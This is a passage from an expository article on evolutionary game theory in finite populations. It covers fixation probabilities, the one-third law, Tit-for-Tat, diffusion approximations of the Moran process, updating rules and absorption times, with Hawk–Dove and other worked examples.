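The formula shows why the others are impossible. If only A can invade, A is fitter in every mixture, so every g_i/f_i is below 1 and so is every q_k. The denominator of ρ_A is then less than N, so ρ_A is above 1/N. If both can invade, the ratios start below 1 and end above it, so the values of q_k fall and then rise. If the last q_k is at most 1, no earlier one can exceed 1, and ρ_A is again above 1/N. If the last q_k is greater than 1, the same argument with A and B swapped shows that ρ_B is above 1/N. So in a coexistence game, selection always favours at least one of the two replacements, however strongly it also pulls the population towards the mixture.

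As N increases, Hawk–Dove goes through four of the eight scenarios. At N = 2 and 3, selection favours only Hawk, both as an invader and as a replacement. At N = 5 and 6, both strategies can invade, but selection favours only Hawk as a replacement. The other two scenarios begin at N = 7 and N = 72.

Taylor and colleagues' coexistence example, with a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1, goes through a similar sequence over a much wider range of population sizes. B dominates up to N = 10. Mutual invasion becomes possible at N = 12, but selection at first still favours only B replacing A. They report that selection favours both replacements from N = 30 and only A replacing B from N = 650. Evaluating the formula directly puts these changes at 26 and about 655. The direction favoured by selection still reverses, from only B replacing A at N = 20 to only A replacing B at N = 1,000.

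### Weak selection and the one-third law

The exact formula is hard to interpret because it multiplies and adds many ratios. It becomes much simpler when the game affects fitness only slightly. Nowak and colleagues introduce a parameter w between 0 and 1, and set fitness equal to 1 − w plus w times the average payoff. Fitness equals payoff at w = 1, and the game has no effect on fitness at w = 0. In the replicator equation, w changes only the speed of evolution, but in a finite population it can also change the outcome.

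The result takes three steps to derive. Recall that h_i is A's lead in total payoff when there are i A-players.

1. For small w, each ratio is close to 1: g_i/f_i ≈ 1 − w·h_i/(N − 1).
2. To the same accuracy, multiplying ratios amounts to adding their small deviations from 1. So q_k ≈ 1 − w(h_1 + … + h_k)/(N − 1).
3. The denominator of ρ_A adds up all the q_k. In that sum h_1 appears N − 1 times, h_2 appears N − 2 times, and in general h_i appears N − i times.

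Selection therefore favours A replacing B if the sum of (N − i)h_i is positive. This sum gives the most weight to A's payoff advantage when A-players are few. Because h_i is linear in i, its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average of i, which is (N + 1)/3. So under weak selection, A is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant if it has the higher payoff when about one third of the population plays A.

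Written out in payoffs, the condition is

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4),

and in a large population it becomes a + 2b > c + 2d. If both pure states are stable under the replicator equation, A has the advantage only above the unstable equilibrium x*. The condition then reduces to x* < 1/3, which is the *one-third law*.

Comparing ρ_A with ρ_B gives a different fraction, one half. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B contains each f_i/g_i exactly once, so under weak selection every mixture has equal weight, and the average value of i is N/2. In a large population, A is therefore more likely to replace B than the reverse if A does better than B when each makes up half the population. When both pure states are stable, this means x* < 1/2, a condition that game theorists call *risk dominance*. *Games in Finite Populations* (Nowak 2006) combines the two results. If x* lies between 1/3 and 2/3, selection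 opposes both replacements. If it lies between 1/3 and 1/2, A is more likely to replace B than B is to replace A, even though a single mutant of either type is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

For coexistence games the inequalities reverse, because A has the advantage below x* rather than above it. In a large population under weak selection, both replacement probabilities exceed the benchmark if x* is between 1/3 and 2/3. Hawk–Dove has x* = 1/2, so both should exceed it. With a baseline fitness of 2, this stops being true at N = 72, because selection is not weak in a population of that size. With a baseline of 100, the formula gives a population of about 236,000 for the change.

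### Tit-for-Tat

Nowak and colleagues' main application is to the evolution of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defection is always the better choice in a single round. But if the same pair plays repeatedly, a player can use Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

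Let A be Tit-for-Tat and B be "always defect", and suppose each pair plays n rounds. The total payoffs are a = 3n, b = n − 1, c = n + 4 and d = n. For n above 2, each strategy is the best reply to itself. A lone Tit-for-Tat player among defectors scores 1 less than they do in the first round and never makes up the difference. The replicator equation therefore predicts that Tit-for-Tat dies out if its share of the population starts below x* = 1/(2n − 3) and spreads if it starts above.

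By the one-third law, n > 3 rounds are enough for selection to favour Tit-for-Tat replacing defection in a large population under weak selection. Smaller populations require longer games, with more than 6.75 rounds for N = 4 and more than 10.5 for N = 3. For N = 2 no number of rounds is enough, because the defector always does better in the direct encounter.

At any fixed strength of selection, there is also an upper limit on the population size at which a single Tit-for-Tat player has a better than neutral chance of taking over. With ten rounds and w = 1, the exact formula gives that player a 17% chance in a population of ten, above the neutral 10%. Its chance stays above 1/N from N = 4 up to about 880. The equilibrium x* is 1/17, so a couple of Tit-for-Tat players are enough to exceed it in a population of 17, but it takes about a hundred in a population of 1,700. A single lineage rarely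 grows that large by chance while selection opposes it.

This makes it easier for cooperation to start, but does not make it likely. Even in the population of ten, a lone Tit-for-Tat player fails about five times in six. Still, cooperators can replace defectors faster than neutral mutants would, without arriving in a group or forming clusters in space.

### Which limit comes first

The upper limit on population size shows that weak selection and a large population are not enough for the one-third law to hold, because the order in which the two approximations are made also matters. Sample and Allen (2016) work out both orders in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*.

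The one-third law holds if selection becomes weak first, for each fixed N, and the population then becomes large. If the population becomes large first, at a fixed strength of selection, the fixation probability of a mutant that does worse when rare (b < d) always falls below 1/N eventually, wherever x* lies. When b > d, A's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if a + b > c + d, apart from ties, so the weights of one third and two thirds no longer appear. In practice, the one-third law requires N to be large while wN stays small. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, a paper on cooperation in groups, makes this explicit by letting wN tend to zero.

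The order also affects what ESS_N requires beyond the infinite-population ESS. Nowak and colleagues conclude that in large populations being an ESS is necessary but not sufficient for being an ESS_N. This is correct under weak selection, where an ESS can still fail the second condition if x* is below 1/3. But if the payoffs and w are fixed and B does strictly better than A against B, B passes both conditions once the population is large enough.

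How large the population must be depends on the game, and no single size is enough for every game. Nowak and colleagues show this with an extreme case. Suppose c = 0, w = 1, and a is very large. A lone A mutant does worse than the residents, but it needs to produce only one surviving offspring before it dies. The two A-players can then meet each other and earn far more than everyone else. The mutant's fixation probability approaches b/(b + d), however large N is. With b = 1 and d = 2, that is one third, even though the residents earn twice as much as the mutant in nearly every encounter.

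### Large populations

At fixed payoffs, the limits are easier to describe than the exact formula. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, write the product of all the fitness ratios as the exponential of a sum of logarithms. In a large population that sum is approximately N times the integral

I = ∫ ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1,

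where f(x) = ax + b(1 − x) and g(x) = cx + d(1 − x) are the average payoffs in the replicator equation. So ρ_B/ρ_A grows or shrinks roughly like e^(NI). If I is positive, B is far more likely to replace A than the reverse, and if it is negative, A has the advantage. Their results for the generic cases are:

| Game | ρ_A in a large population | ρ_B in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| A dominates | approaches 1 − d/b | exponentially small |
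| B dominates | exponentially small | approaches 1 − a/c |
| Both pure states stable | exponentially small | exponentially small |
| Coexistence, I negative | approaches 1 − d/b | exponentially small |
| Coexistence, I positive | exponentially small | approaches 1 − a/c |

The limit 1 − d/b comes from the early steps, when A is rare and an A-player has about b/d times a resident's fitness. With a constant advantage r, the fixation probability in a large population is 1 − 1/r, and here r = b/d. A dominant strategy with a small advantage therefore usually fails to take over, whatever the population size. If b = 1.02 and d = 1, a single dominant mutant takes over in just under 2% of cases.

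Sample and Allen later proved these limits. Their results contradict those of Antal and Scheuring only for coexistence games where I is exactly zero, in which both types of mutant keep a positive chance of taking over. For example, with a = d = 1 and b = c = 2, a lone mutant has a one in two chance of surviving its early steps. If it survives, the two strategies are equally likely to win by symmetry, so each type of mutant has a one in four chance of taking over.

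In Hawk–Dove, I is about 0.061, so Dove wins in the long run and its fixation probability approaches 1/2. In the example with payoffs 1.9, 1.1, 2 and 1, I is about −0.007. A's advantage there builds up much more slowly with N, so B falls below the benchmark only at around 650 individuals, compared with 72 for Hawk.

### The "ab greater than cd" rule

Taylor and colleagues give a simpler criterion for coexistence games: in a sufficiently large population, selection favours A replacing B and opposes B replacing A if and only if ab > cd. This works for both examples. In Hawk–Dove, ab is 4 and cd is 6, so B (Dove) should win. In the other game, ab is 2.09 and cd is 2, so A should win.

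But the rule and the integral give different answers for a = 2, b = 2, c = 3.9 and d = 1. The rule favours A, since ab = 4 and cd = 3.9, while the integral is about +0.137, which favours B. The exact product confirms that B is favoured. At N = 10, a lone B takes over with probability 0.385 and a lone A with probability 0.058, a ratio of 6.65. A's probability is already below the neutral value of 0.1, and because the integral is positive, it shrinks exponentially relative to B's as N grows.

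The integral and the rule disagree because the integral measures the area under the curve ln(g/f), whereas the rule uses only the curve's two ends. The curve starts at ln(d/b) and finishes at ln(c/a), and the average of these values is negative exactly when ab > cd. If the curve is nearly straight, this average is a good estimate of the area. In this game f is always 2 while g rises from 1 to 3.9, so the curve bends well above the straight line between its ends. The average of the ends is slightly negative, about −0.013, but the area is clearly positive.

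The rule is therefore an approximation that works when payoff differences are small relative to the payoffs, since both criteria then reduce to comparing a + b with c + d. Otherwise, the criterion to use is the sign of I, which Sample and Allen proved valid for any fixed payoffs.

### Objections to the benchmark

One objection to 1/N is that it compares a mutant with a hypothetical neutral one rather than with its actual rival. In a Hawk–Dove population of 50, both types of mutant have fixation probabilities above 1/N, so the benchmark doesn't show which type is favored. The ratio ρ_A/ρ_B does, because a lone Dove is about eight times as likely to take over a Hawk population as a lone Hawk is to take over a Dove population. Sample and Allen also find that, at first order, the condition for ρ_A > ρ_B is a + b > c + d whichever limit is taken first, whereas the condition for ρ_A > 1/N depends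 on the order.

This is a good argument for reporting the ratio alongside the benchmark, but not instead of it. The ratio shows which of the two replacements is more likely. When both pure states are stable, one replacement is always more likely than the other, even if both are almost impossible. Only a comparison with a fixed standard shows whether selection protects the residents or speeds up their replacement.

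A second objection concerns the updating rule, which governs births and deaths. Fixation probabilities depend on this rule, although the sign of a payoff difference does not. *On selection in finite populations* points out that almost all results on evolutionary stability in finite populations assume either the Moran process or the Wright–Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the whole population at once. Molina and Earn show that in some games where groups contribute to a shared good, whether a strategy is an ESS_N depends on the updating rule at every population size. They also find a condition on the costs and benefits under which the rule makes no difference in large enough populations.

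Under weak selection the dependence is much smaller. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Lessard and Ladret showed that the one-third law holds for every process in the domain of Kingman's coalescent, a standard model of how family lines merge when traced back in time. This domain covers a large share of the models in population genetics, including many with rules quite unlike Moran's. But *Fixation in large populations* (2014) derives the law as a special case of a more general result and shows that it is not universal. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold if population size varies. So anyone claiming that a strategy is an ESS_N should state the updating rule and the strength of selection along with N.

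### Why a one-mutant test says little about a mixture

Both parts of the ESS_N test start from a population in which all but one individual play the same strategy. The first part concerns the next step and the second concerns the final outcome, so neither measures what happens in between. This omission matters little if both pure states are stable or one strategy dominates, because the population then spends most of its time at or near a pure state. In a coexistence game, however, the population can spend nearly all the time before fixation at a mixture of the two strategies, which the test does not measure.

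If b in Hawk–Dove falls from 4 to 2, a Hawk gains less from meeting a Dove. Dove then earns more than Hawk against either opponent, and under the replicator equation every mixed population evolves to all-Dove. The fixation probabilities hardly change. In a population of 100, a lone Dove takes over with probability 0.49 in the new game and 0.46 in the original, and a lone Hawk's probability is below 1/N in both. In large populations, the limit for Dove is 1/2 in either game because it depends only on a and c. The invasion condition distinguishes the games, since a lone Hawk can invade only in the original, but it gives no information about how long the resulting mixture would last or its proportions of Hawks and Doves.

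For the original game with N = 1,000, a single Hawk among Doves has less than one chance in 10^26 of taking over. By the benchmark, selection very strongly opposes Hawk replacing Dove. Yet the Hawk has about one chance in four of leaving enough descendants to make up close to half the population. The mixture then lasts so long, on average, that the next mutation would almost certainly arrive before either strategy died out. Nρ can't be interpreted as a rate of replacement in this case, because that interpretation assumes that the population is pure again by the time each new mutant appears.

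## When a finite population follows the replicator equation

A Hawk–Dove population of 1,000 spends nearly all its time before fixation close to half Hawks, as the replicator equation predicts. Theorems show that finite populations follow the equation over any limited period, and more closely as the population grows. The agreement eventually fails at every population size because the population reaches fixation.

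### The deterministic approximation theorem

We measure time in units of N steps of the Moran process. Each unit is roughly a generation, since each individual dies about once in that time. Each step changes the share of Hawks by at most 1/N. Over a generation, the random gains and losses largely cancel, while any bias due to selection adds up, so in a large population the bias determines how the share changes.

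Kurtz (1970), in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, turned this idea into a general theorem. The lecture notes *Convergence of Feller Processes* set out its conditions, which for a population's share of A-players amount to the following:

1. The expected rate of change of the share stays bounded as N grows.
2. Individual jumps become negligibly small.
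3. The expected rate of change approaches a function F(x), uniformly over all mixtures. F must not change too abruptly, so that the equation dx/dt = F(x) has only one solution from each starting point.

Let X_N(t) be the random share in a population of size N, and x(t) the solution of the equation. If the starting shares converge to x(0), then for every fixed time span T and every distance δ > 0,

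P(|X_N(t) − x(t)| > δ at some time t ≤ T) → 0 as N → ∞.

Kurtz's processes jump at random times, while the Moran process moves in regular steps. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, treat regular steps and also give a rate. With two strategies in a single population, their bound on the probability above is

2e^(−cδ²N)

for large enough N, where c is a positive constant for a given game, updating rule and time span. Because δ is squared, a band half as wide needs four times the population for the same guarantee. Their version assumes that the transition probabilities depend only on the shares and not on N. The Moran process departs from this slightly, through the self-interaction correction of order 1/N, but Kurtz's third condition allows for discrepancies that vanish.

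### Two orders of limits

The theorem fixes T before N grows, and this order is necessary. At any fixed N, a Hawk–Dove population eventually becomes pure, and a pure state is 1/2 away from x*. For every δ below 1/2, the population therefore strays further than δ from x* at some time with probability 1.

So the answer to where the population ends up depends on which quantity goes to infinity first. Take a population that starts with 70% Hawks:

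| Order | After the first limit | After the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| N → ∞, then t → ∞ | The share of Hawks follows the differential equation | The share is 1/2 |
| t → ∞, then N → ∞ | Every population is all Hawk or all Dove | All Dove, with probability tending to 1 |

In the second order, the population ends up with a single strategy at every N, but which strategy is likely to win depends on N. Starting from 70% Hawks, the exact formula for the Moran process gives Hawk a 70% chance of taking over in a population of ten and about a 1% chance in a population of 100. The average share of Hawks therefore tends to 0 in this order and to 1/2 in the first.

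Benaïm and Weibull use the term "metastability" for the population's eventual departure from the equation's prediction. They also prove that, when time goes to infinity before population size does, a large population spends almost all its time near a set that contains every rest point and every cycle of the differential equation. This is consistent with certain absorption, because the rest points in Hawk–Dove include x = 0 and x = 1. Without mutation, the result doesn't show that the population stays near the stable rest point rather than an unstable one, since a population stuck at all-Dove satisfies it just as well as one that hovers around one half.

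The theorem also doesn't describe invasion by a single mutant. One Hawk among N − 1 Doves is a share of 1/N, which tends to zero as N increases, and the solution of the equation from x = 0 stays at zero. Yet about a quarter of such Hawks start a lineage that grows to a substantial share. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a rare Hawk lineage grows by about a third per generation and needs roughly 3 ln N generations to become common. That time is around 40 generations in a population of a million, and it eventually exceeds any fixed T as N increases. The differential equation describes the invasion once Hawks make up a noticeable share, but it doesn't determine whether they reach that share.

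### Pull and noise

The *diffusion approximation* lies between the exact random process and the differential equation. It keeps the equation's motion and adds noise that matches the size of the process's random fluctuations. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* derives it from the transition probabilities T⁺ and T⁻, which are the chances that the number of A-players rises by one (T⁺) or falls by one (T⁻) in a single step.

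In one step, the share changes by (T⁺ − T⁻)/N on average, and the average squared change is (T⁺ + T⁻)/N². A generation has N steps, so per generation these become

a(x) = T⁺ − T⁻ and b²(x) = (T⁺ + T⁻)/N.

The first is the average rate of change, and the second is the rate at which random variance builds up. Probabilists call a(x) the drift term, which is confusing because biologists use "random drift" for the effect of chance. Here a(x) will be the *pull* and b(x) the *noise*. The share then follows the stochastic differential equation

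dx = a(x)dt + b(x)dW,

where dW stands for independent random shocks with variance dt. Equivalently, the probability density p(x, t) of finding the population at x satisfies a Fokker–Planck equation,

∂p/∂t = −∂(a·p)/∂x + ½ ∂²(b²·p)/∂x².

This comes from a Taylor expansion of the exact equation for the probabilities, dropping terms that are small when N is large. For the Moran process,

a(x) = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)/f̄ and b²(x) = x(1 − x)(f_A + f_B)/(N·f̄),

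where f̄ is the average fitness. The pull does not depend on N, while the noise b(x) shrinks like 1/√N. Without the noise, what remains is the adjusted replicator equation. At any finite N the noise is positive in every mixture and zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so the diffusion can still reach a pure state but cannot leave it.

### How far the mixture strays from x*

Near x*, the pull is approximately −r(x − x*), where r is the rate at which a deviation shrinks. Noise adds b² to the variance per generation, and the pull removes 2r times the current variance. The two balance when the variance equals b²/(2r). For the Moran process, the factor x*(1 − x*) cancels, leaving

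variance of the share ≈ f*/[N(b − d + c − a)],

where f* is the fitness of both strategies at x*, and b without the x is again a payoff. The typical deviation is the square root of this, so it is of order 1/√N.

In Hawk–Dove, f* is 2.5 and b − d + c − a is 2, which gives a variance of 1.25/N and a standard deviation of about 1.12/√N:

| N | Typical deviation, in Hawks | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
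| 100 | 11 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 112 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,118 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 35,000 | 0.0035 |

Larger populations therefore fluctuate by more individuals but by a smaller share of the population. In a population of 100 with 50 Hawks expected, a count of 40 or 62 is unsurprising. In a population of ten, the formula gives a fluctuation of 3.5 Hawks, which is so close to the distance from the balance point to all-Hawk that it means little to speak of fluctuations *around* a mixture.

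Simulations are consistent with this scaling. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* averages a million runs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and finds that both the variance across runs and the gap between the average path and the differential equation fall as 1/N. In *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, Grassi (2026) finds errors of order 1/√N in simulations of a model where players also have changing individual states.

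The diffusion is much less reliable for rare events. In Hawk–Dove, the exact ratio of fixation probabilities, ρ_B/ρ_A, grows roughly like e^(0.0612N). The diffusion gives e^(0.0591N) because it replaces ln(f_A/f_B) with 2(f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), a good approximation when the fitnesses are close. The exponents differ by only 3%, but the resulting ratio is off by a factor of about 8 at N = 1,000 and more than 600 million at N = 10,000. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, find that the diffusion reproduces the exact fixation probabilities under weak selection. Under strong selection, it is safer to use the diffusion for ordinary fluctuations and the exact formulas for extinction.

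### What the updating rule changes

The Moran process requires that an individual's chance of reproducing depend on the fitness of the whole population. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* proposes a rule that uses only local information. A randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/2 + (w/2)(other's payoff − own payoff)/Δ,

where Δ is the largest possible payoff difference and w is the strength of selection. The resulting pull is (w/Δ)x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B), which is the standard replicator equation at a different speed. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends this to any number of strategies. Since only payoff differences enter the rule, raising everyone's baseline fitness has no effect on it. In the Moran process, by contrast, raising the Hawk–Dove baseline from 2 to 100 makes the typical deviation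 more than six times as large, about 7.1/√N.

Benaïm and Weibull describe another imitation rule, in which individuals copy a random member of the population whenever their own payoff falls below an aspiration level. If aspirations are spread evenly over a fixed range that includes all the payoffs, this rule also leads to the replicator equation, apart from a change in speed.

In the Wright–Fisher process, each of the N members of a new generation is independently an A-player with probability x·f_A/f̄. If the strength of selection stays fixed as N grows, the share of A-players can still change substantially in one generation, so the large-population limit is a difference equation, in which the share jumps from one generation to the next, rather than a differential equation. The population can also go from half Hawks to all Doves in one generation, with probability 1/2^N.

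Applied to Hawk–Dove, with Δ = 3 and w = 1 for the local rule, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Large-population limit | Generations from 70% to 55% Hawks | Typical deviation near 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran | Adjusted replicator equation | 6.6 | 1.12/√N |
| Local comparison | Standard replicator equation, slowed by a factor of 3 | 8.8 | 0.87/√N |
| Wright–Fisher | Difference equation | 6 | 0.83/√N |

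All three rules lead to the same mixture. The payoffs alone don't determine how quickly the population reaches that mixture or how close to it the population stays, because both also depend on the rule.

With two interacting populations, the rule can also determine whether a mixture is stable. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* examines Richard Dawkins's "Battle of the Sexes", in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Each choice by one sex favours a change by the other, so the shares cycle. Under the standard replicator equation they circle the mixed equilibrium forever at a constant distance, while under the adjusted equation they spiral into it. The adjusted equation divides by average payoff, which changes only the speed in a single population but also changes the path here, because the two populations have different averages.

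In finite populations, the local rule produces an outward spiral at every N, although the outward tendency shrinks as 1/N. The Moran process spirals outward below a critical population size and inward above it. In small populations, therefore, even the average movement of the Moran process is in the opposite direction to that of its deterministic limit.

### Letting selection weaken as the population grows

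So far the payoffs have stayed fixed as N increased. Many results instead assume that selection weakens as N grows, in which case even a large population may not behave deterministically.

If w is again the weight of payoffs in fitness, and is small, the pull in the Moran process is about w·x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B) per generation, now with f_A and f_B as payoffs, and the variance from noise is about 2x(1 − x)/N. Selection needs on the order of 1/w generations to change the population noticeably, and chance needs on the order of N. The ratio of these times is Nw, and it determines which limit appears:

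| How w shrinks | Nw | Unit of time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly than 1/N | Grows without bound | 1/w generations | Replicator equation |
| In proportion to 1/N | Stays constant | N generations | Diffusion with selection and random drift |
| Faster than 1/N | Tends to zero | N generations | Diffusion with random drift only |

Chalub and Souza (2008) derived these limits for the Moran process and proved convergence in *From discrete to continuous evolution models*. Geneticists call the middle one the Kimura equation. In the first row, average fitness tends to 1 as selection weakens, so the adjustment for average fitness disappears and the Moran process leads to the *standard* replicator equation.

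Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process*, prove the first case for any number of strategies. They let each step last a time τ, with N proportional to τ^(−α) and w to τ^β, and require α + β = 1 and α > 1/2. The first condition makes selection act at a finite speed in the limit, whereas the shares would not move at all if α + β were greater than 1. The second makes w shrink more slowly than 1/N, so that the noise vanishes.

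For Hawk–Dove under weak selection, the typical deviation from one half is about 1/√(2Nw). In a population of a million with w = 0.001, that is 2.2 percentage points. With w = 0.000001, the formula gives 71 points, which exceeds the largest possible deviation of 50, so selection is too weak to hold the population near the mixture. The same population size can therefore be effectively infinite for one trait while chance dominates another.

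The same quantity determines which result is accurate when weak selection is combined with a large population. For a mutant with a constant small advantage s, Sample and Allen obtain a fixation probability of 1/N + s/2 if selection weakens first and s if the population grows first. In a population of 1,000, the first expression is accurate for s = 0.0001, where Ns is 0.1, and the second for s = 0.01, where Ns is 10. Between these values, s/(1 − e^(−Ns)) is a good approximation. It approaches the first expression as Ns becomes small and the second as Ns becomes large.

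Traulsen and colleagues show that, in games where both pure states are stable, Nw also determines which of the two definitions of stability applies. ESS_N and the one-third law matter when Nw is small, and the infinite-population ESS is sufficient when Nw is large. At intermediate values the threshold depends on all the payoffs, so no fixed fraction replaces one third. They obtain the same two extremes for the Moran, local comparison and Wright–Fisher processes, although the noise in the Wright–Fisher process takes the simple weak-selection form only when Nw² is also small.

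### When infinite-population stability carries over

If agreement depends on Nw, increasing N cannot guarantee it for every mutant, because a mutant that differs very little from the residents may affect fitness so little that Nw is still tiny. This helps explain why the invasion test alone is not enough in general at any population size, as Molina and Earn proved.

Their analysis uses the shared-good game from earlier, also called the *snowdrift game*. Let C(x) be the cost of contributing x, and B the benefit that each of the n group members gets from the total contribution. In an infinite population, a contribution X* is stable if B′(nX*) = C′(X*) and B″(nX*) < C″(X*), where primes denote derivatives. The first condition makes X* a candidate, as before, and the second ensures that a small deviation in either direction lowers the deviator's payoff.

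In one example, groups of five form within a population of 200, the benefit is the square of the group's total contribution, and contributing x costs about 2x + 1.009x². Residents contribute 0.2571, the candidate for a stable strategy at this population size. The candidate in an infinite population is 0.2506. A lone mutant that contributes slightly more or less is less fit than the residents, but once there are two such mutants, they are fitter. In ten million simulated runs per mutant strategy, mutants whose contributions were close to the residents' took over more often than 1 in 200 times, the rate for a neutral mutant.

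A larger population does not solve the problem in this game. The break-even number of mutants rises with N, but its share of the population settles at about 0.12%. This is far below one third, so by the reasoning behind the one-third law, a Moran-like process favours the takeover of a sufficiently similar mutant at every large N.

Molina and Earn also ask which conclusions hold for *any* selection process, by which they mean any mutation-free rule under which the fitter type is expected to increase. In large populations, apart from ties, the answer depends on who is fitter when mutants have almost taken over:

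- If (2n − 1)B″(nX*) < C″(X*), the residents are still fitter at that point. Every selection process then opposes both invasion and fixation by sufficiently similar mutants.
- If the inequality is reversed, the mutants are fitter by then. Some selection processes favour their fixation and others oppose it, however large the population is.

This is because selection processes can differ in how strongly they respond to fitness differences at each stage of an invasion. If the residents are fitter at every stage, this can't change which type selection favors. If the advantage shifts from residents to mutants as mutants become more common, a process that responds most strongly when mutants are rare helps the residents, and one that responds most strongly when they are common helps the mutants.

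A game always falls in the first category when marginal costs rise and marginal benefits diminish, since C″ is then positive and B″ negative. Molina and Earn regard this as the biologically sensible case, and in it the infinite-population model gives the right answer for large populations whatever the updating rule. The example with 200 individuals falls in the second category because each additional contribution is worth more than the last, making (2n − 1)B″ equal to 18, while C″ is only about 2.

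## How long a mixed population lasts

A Hawk–Dove population of ten that starts with five Hawks keeps both strategies for about nine generations on average. With 50 Hawks out of 100, the average is about 18,000 generations, and with 500 out of 1,000, it is about 7.5 × 10^34. Each of these populations will eventually lose one strategy, but the largest would keep both for far longer than any species has existed.

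### Three different averages

Traulsen and Hauert distinguish three mean times. The *unconditional* absorption time t_i is the mean number of steps until either strategy disappears, starting from i A-players. The *conditional* time t_i^A averages only over runs that end in all-A, and t_i^B only over runs that end in all-B. With φ_i again the probability that A takes over,

t_i = φ_i·t_i^A + (1 − φ_i)·t_i^B.

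For a lone Hawk among 99 Doves, the mean unconditional time is about 4,300 generations. If we count only the runs in which Hawks take over, the mean is about 17,800. The unconditional mean is lower because about three in four Hawk lineages die out almost at once.

### The exact formula

The equation for t_i has the same form as the one for the fixation probability, plus 1 for the step that passes:

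t_i = 1 + P(i → i + 1)t_(i+1) + P(i → i − 1)t_(i−1) + [1 − P(i → i + 1) − P(i → i − 1)]t_i,

with t_0 = t_N = 0. Rearranging as before gives

t_(i+1) − t_i = (g_i/f_i)(t_i − t_(i−1)) − 1/P(i → i + 1).

These equations determine every t_i. Antal and Scheuring solved the corresponding equations for the conditional times. For a single mutant that takes over, their solution is equivalent to

t_fix = the sum, over n from 1 to N − 1, of φ_n(1 − φ_n) / (P(n → n + 1)[φ_(n+1) − φ_n]).

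The term for n is the mean number of steps the population spends with exactly n A-players on the way to fixation. In the neutral case, φ_n is n/N and every term equals N, so a successful neutral mutant takes an average of N(N − 1) steps to reach fixation, or N − 1 generations of N steps each.

When a single Hawk takes over a Hawk–Dove population of four, the population spends on average 3.8 steps with one Hawk, 4.4 with two and 4.3 with three. The total is 12.5 steps, barely more than the 12 expected under neutral drift.

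The same sum gives the unconditional time from any starting number i if φ_n(1 − φ_n) is replaced by φ_m(1 − φ_M), where m is the smaller of i and n and M is the larger. The Hawk–Dove times given here come from these sums, except at N = 1,000, where they come from a large-population approximation accurate to about 1%.

### Why a lone Hawk and a lone Dove take equally long

Antal and Scheuring found that when a single A-player takes over a population of B-players, it needs the same time on average as a single B-player taking over a population of A-players, whatever the payoffs and population size. In a Hawk–Dove population of 100, a lone Dove is about 170 times as likely to take over as a lone Hawk, but either one needs about 17,800 generations on average when it does.

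Their explanation pairs each path to all-A with a path to all-B. Take a population of four in which the number of A-players goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. Remove the final 4, read the rest backwards and add a 0, which gives 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. This path starts with a single B-player and ends in all-B, also after five steps. Write λ_i for the probability of a step up from i and μ_i for that of a step down. The probabilities of the two paths are

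(λ_1λ_2λ_3) × λ_1μ_2 and (μ_1μ_2μ_3) × λ_1μ_2.

The detour contributes the factor λ_1μ_2 in both directions. The remaining factor is the product of all the upward probabilities in one direction and of all the downward probabilities in the other. This holds for every pair of paths, including those on which the population sometimes stays where it is, because every path to all-A crosses each gap upward once more than downward. The probabilities of the two sets of paths therefore differ only by a constant factor, which makes one outcome more likely than the other but cancels when we average over successful runs alone.

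The argument shows that the two times have the same distribution, not just the same mean. *When the mean is not enough* (2015) derives the same result by another method. The result applies to any process whose state is fully described by the number of A-players, provided that number changes by at most one at a time.

The number of mutants is usually not enough to describe a population on a network, because their positions also matter. Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026), in *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*, trace the symmetry back to Maruyama and Kimura and show that it holds only on rings and on complete networks, where all individuals are neighbours.

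### How the time grows with population size

The exact sum is hard to read, so Antal and Scheuring also worked out how it grows in large populations at fixed payoffs:

| Game | Steps until a successful lone mutant takes over | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy dominates | N ln N | ln N |
| Both pure states stable | N ln N | ln N |
| Payoffs tie against one opponent only | N^(3/2) | √N |
| Neutral | N² | N |
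| Coexistence | √N·e^(κN) | e^(κN)/√N |

The entries leave out constant factors, and κ is a positive number that depends on the game.

The logarithm for dominance comes from the start and end of the process. A rare mutant with an advantage multiplies at a roughly constant rate per generation, so it needs about ln N generations to become common. The last residents then decline at a roughly constant rate, which takes another multiple of ln N. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues calculate that even a mutant of unlimited fitness needs (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps to take over a complete network, or about 513 for N = 100, because near the end most mutant offspring replace other mutants.

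Fixation is just as fast when both pure states are stable, which is more surprising because a mutant then has to increase against selection until it passes x*. Nearly all such mutants fail. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, point out that the longer a lineage stays where selection opposes it, the less likely it is to survive, so the few that succeed do so quickly. In a coexistence game, a lineage can return to the mixture repeatedly and still reach fixation much later.

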